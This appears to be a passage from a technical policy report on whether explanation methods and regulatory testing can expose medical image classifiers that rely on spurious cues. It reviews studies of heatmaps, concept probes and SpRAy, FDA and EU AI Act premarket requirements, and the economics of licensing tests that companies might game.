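Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their evidence is less clear than they suggest. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of spurious and normal models looked quite different, with a similarity of only 0.32–0.42. The tables don't include the similarity between two normal models trained from different random seeds, which would show whether the tag caused the difference. The conclusion is still plausible, because a tester normally receives one model with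 no normal copy to compare it with, and a heatmap that differs from a normal model's may not look wrong on its own.

The other two kinds of explanation also depended on the tester knowing the cue. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the tester asked about them, but did poorly on the blur. It raised no false alarm for normal models. When the tester asked only about parts of the hand, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

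When a test image contained the cue, training-example attribution returned more training images with the same cue. But the tester had to choose such an image and notice what the results had in common. One standard quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image, could mislead because it was higher for spurious models.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

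Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

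| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject it, but those who saw heatmaps or concept scores were more hesitant, rating it 3 and the normal model 4. Participants who saw only predictions rated both models 4. Influential training examples lowered the ratings of both models, so they didn't help participants tell the two apart. A rating of 3 might lead a careful regulator to ask more questions, but it would not keep a model off the market.

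### A classifier that reads explanations

In a reply published the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* whether the explanations contained information that people were failing to see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a model that relies on a cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from unseen models, where 50% is chance.

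They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind.

| Explanation | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
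|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the cue in those heatmaps.

They also criticise the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. On artificial heatmaps, an ideal explanation scored 1.00 for detecting a known cue, but pure noise scored 0.97. The images in this test were much simpler than X-rays, and Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images. Still, if noise can score 0.97 on one dataset and close to zero on another, the measure can't have fixed thresholds for "weak" and "high".

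The reply shows that explanations contain more information than people get from them, but not that anyone can use them to find an unknown cue. To train the classifier, Cardozo and colleagues needed many models known to rely on the cue, and they tested the classifier on other models with the *same* cue. Training it on stripes and testing it on squares would have been closer to a regulator's problem. A tester who can already name the cue would also find it much easier to add the cue to some images and see whether the predictions change than to train 200 models. The practical finding of Adebayo and colleagues therefore stands.

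### SpRAy with ten contradicting images

Neither study included SpRAy. Delzer and Bender tested it in April 2026 under conditions they consider realistic for medicine, with few images and a strong cue. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and in some versions the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the images. That left only 10 images in each of the two groups where the cue and label disagreed, 8 for training and 2 for validation.

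SpRAy's results depended on how simple the cue was. When the cue was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square, SpRAy sorted nearly all the images correctly. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, only 6 of the 30 images SpRAy put into one of the rare groups belonged there. When the cue for blond hair was the person's sex, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

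Even these results required help that a regulator would not have. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on plots. They also tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

In another respect, Delzer and Bender's assessment may be too harsh. In images of breast cancer tissue, SpRAy picked out a group with a black bar across part of the picture. All the images with the bar happened to belong to one class, so the bar was a spurious cue that nobody had planted. In the photographs of faces, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both results as failures because SpRAy was meant to find the cues they had chosen. A tester looking for unknown cues would find the black bar a useful lead, although it could distract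 from a less conspicuous cue that affects many more predictions.

After finding the cue, the developer still has to choose a corrected model. The best score among many candidates is biased upward, as in the earlier example of a provider choosing among 20 copies, and the bias is severe with only four validation images from the rare groups. If 20 candidates are each right half the time in those groups and their errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right.

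Delzer and Bender ran into this problem repeatedly. In one experiment with the watermarked faces, they used SpRAy's labels to correct the model and chose the version with the best validation score. Its average accuracy over the four groups was 57.0% on the test images, compared with 68.7% when they used the true labels. Another of the 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the model corrected with true labels, but they had no reason to choose it based on the validation images.

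Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the most successful correction method in the study, did not require anyone to name the cue. It uses an image generator to change a picture as little as possible until the model's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the edited picture belongs to the new class. If the model predicts "smiling" but only the watermark has changed, the expert rejects the new label, and the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label. The share of edits that the expert accepts is also a possible test for unknown cues, because a low share means that irrelevant edits often change the prediction.

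CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine experiments with the true group labels. But Bender helped develop the method, and a model trained on balanced data took the expert's place. In one version of the tissue dataset, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The method also depends on the generator making realistic changes that an expert can interpret, which is difficult in medical images.

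### Concept probes that track something else

Work from late 2025 casts doubt on concept scores even when the tester has named the right concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "building", on the internal representations of a standard image network. They then ran each probe on images without the concept and collected those it wrongly flagged. They trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples, so the second "horse" probe never saw a picture of a horse labelled "horse".

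The second probes still detected the original concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

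Some of the overlap may be legitimate, since a picture of a cow that the horse probe flags by mistake contains legs and fur, which horses also have. But the result still shows that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish what it has learned. If a provider cites an accurate probe as evidence that its arthritis model relies on the concept "worn joint", the probe may instead have learned to recognise older patients or a particular scanner.

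### Cues that are missing from the test image

A heatmap can only highlight what is in the image. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a classifier for sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep, but not in the test images. The classifier learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. For one of these mistakes, a common heatmap method called Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, so a tester would see a wrong answer with the right part of the image highlighted.

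To find the cause, Bacha and George traced the prediction back to the training images. For each training image, they calculated

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train),

where each ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on one image with respect to the model's parameters. If S is close to 1, a training step that reduces the error on the training image also tends to reduce it on the test image. The most influential images were sheep with the red square. They then made a heatmap of S over the pixels of such a training image, and it highlighted the square.

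This improves on test-time heatmaps because the tester doesn't have to start from an image that contains the cue. But the planted cue was easy to see, and the tester still has to recognise the highlighted area as irrelevant. A slight blur might be as hard to notice in the training images as it was with Adebayo and colleagues' heatmaps. The method also needs the provider's training data.

Another approach requires the object's location but no prior guess about the cue. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, studied networks that divide an image into 196 patches and can work with some of them missing. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct label fell. They then divided the largest fall outside a box around the object by the largest fall inside it. If removing a watermark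 patch lowers confidence by 30 points and removing the object's most important patch lowers it by 10, the ratio is 3.

The method found photographs in which the model relied more on a watermark than on the object, without anyone naming watermarks in advance. It also flagged many cases that are harder to judge. The classes with the highest ratios, roughly 3 to 5, included table-tennis balls and space bars. A table-tennis ball may fill only one patch, so it is reasonable for a model to use the rest of the scene. Kang and colleagues therefore say the ratio measures reliance on the area outside the box, which is not always spurious.

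A low ratio can also be misleading. The glaucoma models that used the size of the optic disc would probably pass, because that cue lies inside the relevant area. A model that recognises the hospital from traces throughout an X-ray might also pass, because removing one patch leaves the same information in many others.

### What a clean explanation is worth to a regulator

The value of a clean explanation depends on how often a flawed model would produce one. Suppose half of submitted models rely on some unknown cue, and the heatmaps look clean for 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. Clean heatmaps then raise the probability that a model is sound from 50% to only 54%. If just 10% of flawed models had clean heatmaps, the probability would rise to 90%. Nobody knows these rates for unknown cues in real products, so a regulator can't treat clean heatmaps as evidence that a model relies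 on no spurious features.

A regulator could use the design of Adebayo and colleagues to measure how often readers of explanations catch models that rely on particular kinds of cue. The provider would train some copies of its model with planted cues and some without, and independent readers would try to identify the flawed copies using only the explanations. If the readers identified all of 20 flawed copies, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of such models. It would also have to count how many sound copies they flagged. The result would apply only to cues like the planted ones, because readers who can spot a tag may still miss a blur.

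For a known cue, a provider can make the narrower claim that explanations of images containing the cue, computed for the class associated with it, show no sign that the model uses it. Even then, adding or removing the cue and measuring the change in predictions is more direct, and this worked as the reference test for the tag, the stripes and the blur. Explanations are more useful for finding possible cues to test. If SpRAy finds a black bar, the regulator can ask the provider to test the model with and without it, and that result can count as evidence whether or not the heatmap was right.

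The provider should not choose which explanations to submit. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers manipulated explanations, and Bacha and George cite experiments in which heatmaps stayed much the same after researchers randomised the network's parameters. A regulator would need to pick the images and run the methods itself. It would need access to the model's internals for gradient heatmaps and SpRAy, and also to the training data for tracing predictions to their source.

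## What regulators in the United States and the European Union ask for before deployment

In the United States, companies already need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell classifiers that read medical images, because the FDA regulates such software as a medical device. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). FDA authorisation is the closest working example of a licence for classifiers. The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and many providers will assess their own systems.

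### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall into the middle one. A company with a moderate-risk device normally uses the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate does not have to use AI.

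If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification. If the FDA grants the request, it sets rules, called special controls, for all devices of that type. Caption Health, for example, requested one in September 2022 for software that measures how well the heart pumps. The FDA granted the request in February 2023 and added the rules to the federal regulations with its *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026). Other companies can now use Caption Health's software as a predicate if their products meet the same rules.

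High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to produce clinical evidence. Few AI devices take this route. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI authorisations for the quarter. Of these, 84 were 510(k) clearances and two were De Novo classifications.

Substantial equivalence compares a new device with an older one, so it doesn't directly show whether either relies on a spurious feature. If the older device does well partly because of a spurious cue in the test data, a new device that relies on the same cue could match it on similar data. Whether the FDA notices this reliance depends on the evidence it requests.

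### The FDA's draft guidance

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025, sets out what the agency would like to see. Finalising it was a second-tier goal in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The agency moved that goal to the top tier for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, so the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Even a final version would not bind companies. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

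In its draft, the FDA explains that a model can learn spurious features that are unique to particular scanners or hospitals and have little to do with the patient's condition. It gives the example of a dataset in which the photographs of melanoma include a ruler, or in which the same instrument imaged all the patients with the disease. It also warns that a model may use race or age, or something correlated with them, because patients from one group were more likely to have the disease in the training data. Spurious correlations are particularly hard to find if the validation data contain the same confounders, the FDA's word for such factors.

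The main remedy is to test the model on data from other sites. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that the developers have no access to the test data. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

The company should also write a statistical plan. The plan should include:

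- criteria for success and failure, chosen in advance and justified on clinical grounds
- the null hypothesis and the alternative
- a sample large enough to give adequate power
- a way to control the overall rate of false positives when there are several tests
- an analysis by subgroup, including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera

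This is close to the hypothesis test needed for a licence. The FDA also asks which version of the model the company tested, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the test data without the agency's agreement.

The subgroup analysis is weaker than it looks, because the sample doesn't have to be large enough for a statistical test in a subgroup unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients. Suppose a test includes 25 patients with the disease whose images came from one brand of scanner, and the model detects it in 20 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 61% to 91%, so a regulator could not tell whether the model works well or fails on that scanner.

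For software that helps doctors interpret images, the most important evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. The study measures how much the software helps doctors, but a model can help to some extent while relying on the wrong features, as the hip-fracture classifier did in the simulation by Badgeley and colleagues.

The draft's sections on data and validation don't mention any test that would show directly whether a model relies on a cue, such as masking part of an image or swapping a marker. A company could submit such a test voluntarily. If the test used artificial images, the FDA would want the company to explain how it generated them and why they suit the purpose. The FDA also asks for a description of the model that would let a competent practitioner build an equivalent one. That gives a regulator more than query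 access, but to run ShorT, which trains 125 versions of a model, the regulator would also need the training data.

### Binding rules on confounders

Some of what the draft recommends is already compulsory for certain types of device. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a 2020 rule in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous. The test data must contain enough cases from important subsets of patients to estimate the device's performance in each, with confidence intervals. These subsets may be defined, for example, by "clinically relevant confounders", by other diseases or by how the hospital took the image. The label must also summarise how the test cases divide by confounders such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

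The rules for devices like Caption Health's contain nearly the same wording. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* also requires test data independent of the training data, and a description of important subsets in the training data. That description could help a reviewer identify a spurious cue before testing. If nearly all the patients with a disease came from one hospital, a breakdown of the training data by hospital and diagnosis would show it.

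Both sets of rules therefore require companies to compare groups, but neither specifies a minimum number of cases, a maximum width for the confidence intervals or a minimum performance in each subset. They also don't list the confounders a company has to consider. A scanner clearly falls under imaging equipment. It is less clear that a company would have to check a hospital's printed tag, because the tag has no clinical meaning, although a reviewer could argue that it is part of how the hospital takes its images.

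### What results by site can reveal

A regulator may be able to infer more from the test results than the rules require, depending on how the company reports them. The arthritis classifier that reads the hospital's tag is a useful example. If the company tests it at hospital A, where 90% of patients have arthritis, and at hospital B, where 10% do, the results are:

| Hospital | Accuracy | Arthritis patients detected | Healthy patients correctly cleared |
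|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 0% | 100% |

If a company reported only accuracy by site, its model would seem to work equally well at both hospitals. The other two columns show that the model gives every patient at a given hospital the same answer. Those columns use the same images and predictions, so a regulator could ask for them with almost no extra work.

Testing at new hospitals would also expose this rule, but good results at three new hospitals are only limited evidence that a model will work at others. Suppose a model fails at one in five hospitals because of some cue. If a company picks three hospitals at random, the chance that the model works at all three is 0.8³, or 51%. It would take 14 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%. Testing more patients at the same three hospitals doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about how the model performs at other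 hospitals. In practice, companies don't pick sites at random, and hospitals that keep well-organised image archives may resemble one another.

Good results at other hospitals also don't show which features the model uses, because some cues, such as the chest tubes that Zech and colleagues describe, help predict disease at many hospitals. A regulator could conclude from a successful test at three sites that the model performs well on patients and equipment like those at the sites, but not that it detects the disease itself.

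### What the public summaries disclose

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most authorisations. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 93 did not report an evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

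In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Of those 505, 145 (29%) had published sex-specific data and 117 (23%) had published age-specific data.

These figures cover only public disclosures, and many of the devices predate the draft guidance. The FDA sees the full submission, which may contain subgroup results that the summary leaves out, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device usually has only the public documents. If the summary doesn't name the test sites or scanners, the hospital can't tell whether its own patients and equipment resemble those in the test.

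The FDA's draft proposes that companies include more detail about the model and its validation in these summaries, and it provides an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. The added detail would also help outside researchers, who could, for instance, look for devices whose test sites all treat the same kind of patient and test those devices elsewhere.

### Updates approved in advance

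Since 2022, American law has allowed a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing changes it plans to make after approval. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. For example, a company that plans to retrain its arthritis classifier on images from a new scanner would specify in advance where the images will come from, which test the new version must pass and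 what happens if it fails. Changes outside the plan can require a new submission.

The rules for Caption Health's type of device legally require some of this. The company must document the planned changes and assess their risks. The label must state that the device has a plan for changes, give a version history and explain how users will learn of changes. One risk the FDA identified in setting these rules is that an update could make the device worse at something it already did.

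A plan protects against spurious features only if it includes tests for them. If a plan required only a test of overall accuracy, any of the 100 language models that D'Amour and colleagues trained would pass, however much the model relied on gender. If the original authorisation depended on a marker swap or on performance in a particular group, the plan should require the developers to repeat that test on every new version, with images they have not used before.

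Few companies use these plans so far. Innolitics found references to them in 12 of the 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026. The plans cover changes that the company makes itself. But if a hospital starts to treat different patients, the evidence may no longer apply even though the model stays the same, and detecting this depends on monitoring after approval.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has two main categories of high-risk system. One covers listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The other covers AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU product law, such as most diagnostic software. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI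 Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. Providers must examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act as adopted lets providers process sensitive data, such as race, when this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Without that permission, a provider might have no labels for comparing error rates between racial groups.

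Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article sets no numerical level for accuracy, robustness or resilience. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds. As in the FDA's draft, these criteria must be defined before the test, but the provider chooses them.

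The tag classifier could come close to meeting these duties. If its stated purpose is to detect arthritis at hospitals A and B, a random fifth of the images from those hospitals is representative of the patients it is meant for. The provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 90%. The duty to examine the data for bias is the most likely to expose the fault, because the share of patients with arthritis differs so much between the hospitals. But someone would have to think of comparing the hospitals and check whether the model uses the difference.

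Who assesses a system depends on its use. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can either assess its own system or use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do assessments. Other biometrics providers generally have to use a notified body. Medical devices go through the assessment that medical device law already requires, which for most diagnostic software also involves a notified body.

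A classifier that ranks job applicants will therefore not need a licence in the sense used here. Its provider will decide whether the evidence is good enough, sign a declaration and put the system on the market. Authorities can investigate later and demand the documentation. An outside assessor would review an arthritis classifier before it went on sale, which is closer to the American system.

Article 43 also has a European counterpart to the change control plan. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after going on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

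Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules for these two device types name a test for spurious features. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding duties, so a standard that named such a test would have considerable influence. In its draft, the FDA refers companies to AAMI CR34971, guidance on applying a general risk-management standard to machine learning. Such guidance can help a company list hazards, but a regulator would still have to specify which cue to change, how many images to use and how large a change in the predictions is acceptable.

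### The argument for licensing

Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), two legal scholars, argue in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* that providers should have to justify a high-risk system before anyone uses it, by showing that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They object that AI regulation has relied on reacting to harm after it happens, when the people affected often have little chance of redress. They see the EU's AI Act as a first attempt to require such justification, and want to broaden its scope, strengthen its requirements and make the justification more transparent.

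Their proposal places the burden of proof on the provider, as does the null hypothesis that Singh and colleagues use. This matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody has tested the arthritis classifier on healthy patients from hospital A, a regulator that had to prove a fault would have no evidence of one, and the model would stay on the market. Under a licensing system, the provider would have to test the classifier on those patients before deploying it.

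Tests can support the part of the justification about accuracy better than the part about appropriateness. A regulator can set an accuracy threshold for each group and calculate the chance of wrongful approval, but it can't do that for questions of appropriateness, such as whether a diagnostic model should use a patient's age.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require approval before the release of an advanced AI model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FDA's record offers limited guidance for general-purpose models because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026.

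### Delay, cost and entrenchment

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review for manufacturers that already had a clearance and met certain conditions, such as monitoring their products after sale. The company objected that the existing routes were "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", as quoted in Radiology Business's *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

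Delay harms patients if a device would help them. Innolitics found a median review time of 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k) applications in the second quarter of 2026, and 29 days for Special 510(k)s, a shorter version. The two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days. Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. It blames regulation for the low figure.

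That explanation is incomplete at best. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025. With so many products on the market, low use probably has other causes, such as payment or the work of fitting the software into a hospital's systems.

The FDA refused the request in April 2026, arguing that an earlier clearance doesn't show that a company will develop its next device properly. It cited its own records of all the devices it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every application on hold during review, each time for reasons that included problems with test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product of this general kind. Carey doesn't report how serious the problems were,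 so some may have been easy to fix. Still, the holds suggest that reviewers regularly find gaps in the evidence that experienced companies have missed.

Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a device less safe or effective. The FDA replied that a doctor often doesn't know the true answer when the software gives its result. In breast screening, for example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether an alarm was false. Errors are even harder to notice when a model relies on a spurious feature, because the model can be right for most of the patients a doctor sees and wrong mainly in a small group. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limitations of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons.

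The work needed to gather evidence depends heavily on which groups the regulator wants to examine. A company needs about 246 patients from a group to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points. If the group makes up 1% of patients, the company may have to search the records of about 24,600 people to find them. A large company with access to several hospital archives can do this more easily than a new one. A regulator could reduce this advantage by maintaining its own test sets, but it would have to keep them secret and replace them as companies learned what they contained.

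High costs can entrench the companies that have already paid them, and so can an exemption. Harrison.ai's proposal would have exempted manufacturers with an existing clearance but still required a full review for newcomers. The Radiological Society of North America pointed out that the exemption would also have covered entirely new products based on different data or techniques.

Under the predicate system, the first company with a new type of device goes through the De Novo process, and later companies can follow with an ordinary 510(k), which took roughly half as long or less in the 2026 figures. A later company mainly has to match the older device and meet the existing rules for its type. If those rules don't require a test of a particular cue, the company has little reason to run one that could delay its clearance.

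## Why a pass-or-fail test attracts models that should fail

A provider usually knows more about its model than the regulator does, because it has the training data, the versions it discarded and the results of its own tests. The provider can use this knowledge to decide whether to apply for a licence, so the regulator's choice of test affects who applies as well as who passes.

### When it pays to apply

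Suppose a provider pays C for the test, earns R if the regulator approves its model, and earns nothing otherwise. A model that fails the requirement passes with probability α, the wrongful approval rate. Its provider therefore makes money on average by applying whenever

αR > C.

A model that meets the requirement passes with probability equal to the test's power, so its provider gains by applying only if power × R > C, where R is the return from a licence and C is the cost of applying.

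Suppose the test fee C is $2 million, a licence brings in revenue R of $100 million, and a bad model has a probability α of 5% of passing. A provider with a bad model then expects revenue of $5 million and a profit of $3 million, even though it will fail 95% of the time. To remove the expected profit, the regulator has to lower α to C/R, which is 2%, or raise the fee to $5 million.

In the earlier arthritis test, with 200 patients and a pass mark of 170, α was about 4%. Raising the mark to 172 lowers it to 1.8%. The power falls from 99% to 97% for a model that detects arthritis in 90% of patients, and from 55% to 39% for one that detects it in 85%. The providers of both models would still apply, because even a 39% chance of earning $100 million is worth far more than the fee.

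In a small market, the fee can keep good models out. If approval is worth only $3 million and the pass mark is 170, the provider of the 85% model expects to earn $1.65 million, which is less than the $2 million fee, so it does not apply.

C includes only what the provider would save by not applying, so it excludes money already spent on training. Testing a finished classifier on a few hundred labelled images may cost much less than a clinical trial. If the test cost $200,000 and approval was worth $100 million, α would have to be 0.2% or lower to deter a provider whose model should fail.

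### Twenty attempts

A provider that fails can retrain its model and apply again. If α is 5% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad models passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A provider that paid $2 million per attempt and stopped at the first approval, or after 20 attempts, would on average spend about $26 million and earn about $64 million.

With α at 2%, a provider breaks even on average on each attempt, so it has no financial reason to repeat the test. But if it made 20 attempts anyway, it would have a 33% chance of approval. The break-even result assumes that the provider pays a new fee for every attempt. If one fee covered all 20, the regulator would have to lower α to about 0.1% per attempt to keep the total chance of approval at 2%.

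A provider could also gain extra chances within a single test by watching the results arrive and stopping when they look good. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design contracts in which the provider pays one entry fee and may stop whenever it likes, but no stopping rule gives a bad provider a profit on average. The reward can grow with the evidence, as in the 2026 licensing proposal.

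### What approval of a placebo is worth

The condition on bad applicants comes from the economist Aleksey Tetenov's 2016 work, which *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) reviews. Bates, Jordan and colleagues developed the condition into a broader theory in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). They assume that a company knows the quality of its product and maximises expected profit, while the regulator doesn't know the quality of any product, or even how common bad ones are. They call a contract "incentive-aligned" if a company with a bad product can't expect to earn more than C.

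In the paper's introductory example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing while an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and all the companies run trials. On average, the regulator approves one ineffective drug for every 0.8 effective ones, so about 56% of the approved drugs don't work.

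Their main theorem is that the incentive-aligned contracts are exactly those with the best worst-case result for the regulator. If bad products can make a profit, the worst case is a market where nearly every potential applicant has a bad product, and the harm from wrongful approvals outweighs the benefit of the few good products. If bad products can't make a profit, the worst case is that nobody applies and nothing changes. This standard is cautious, so a regulator with good evidence that most applicants have sound products might reasonably accept a higher α.

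Bad products become profitable when the regulator sets α without considering C and R. The all-or-nothing reward is not itself the problem. Bates and colleagues show that if there were only one kind of bad product, a company that could choose any incentive-aligned contract would choose a pass-or-fail test with α equal to C/R.

To see whether this happens in practice, Bates and colleagues calculated what a company could expect to gain by submitting a placebo to the FDA. They simplified the agency's practice to three standards and assumed that the final trials cost $50 million in total:

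| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

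The usual requirement of two successful trials deters companies from testing placebos unless the drug would be extremely profitable. The loosest standard is more lenient than the FDA normally is, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The assumed trial cost is also low. Bates and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the average at $255 million, and at that cost a company with a placebo worth $10 billion if approved would expect to lose about $205 million under the middle standard. They chose a low figure because a bluffing company would run small, cheap trials.

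### When the provider chooses the sample size

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the provider decide how much evidence to collect. It pays a fixed cost c₀ plus c for each of n patients, and chooses n to maximise

R × (chance of passing with n patients) − c₀ − cn.

A provider whose product is worse than the existing standard chooses the smallest sample allowed, because more data would cost more and make failure more likely. A product exactly as good as the standard passes with probability α whatever the sample size. Its provider therefore breaks even when

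α = (c₀ + c × n_min) / R,

where n_min is the smallest sample allowed. This is C/R again. Below this critical value, no provider with a bad product applies. Above it, the rate of wrongful approvals tends to rise with α.

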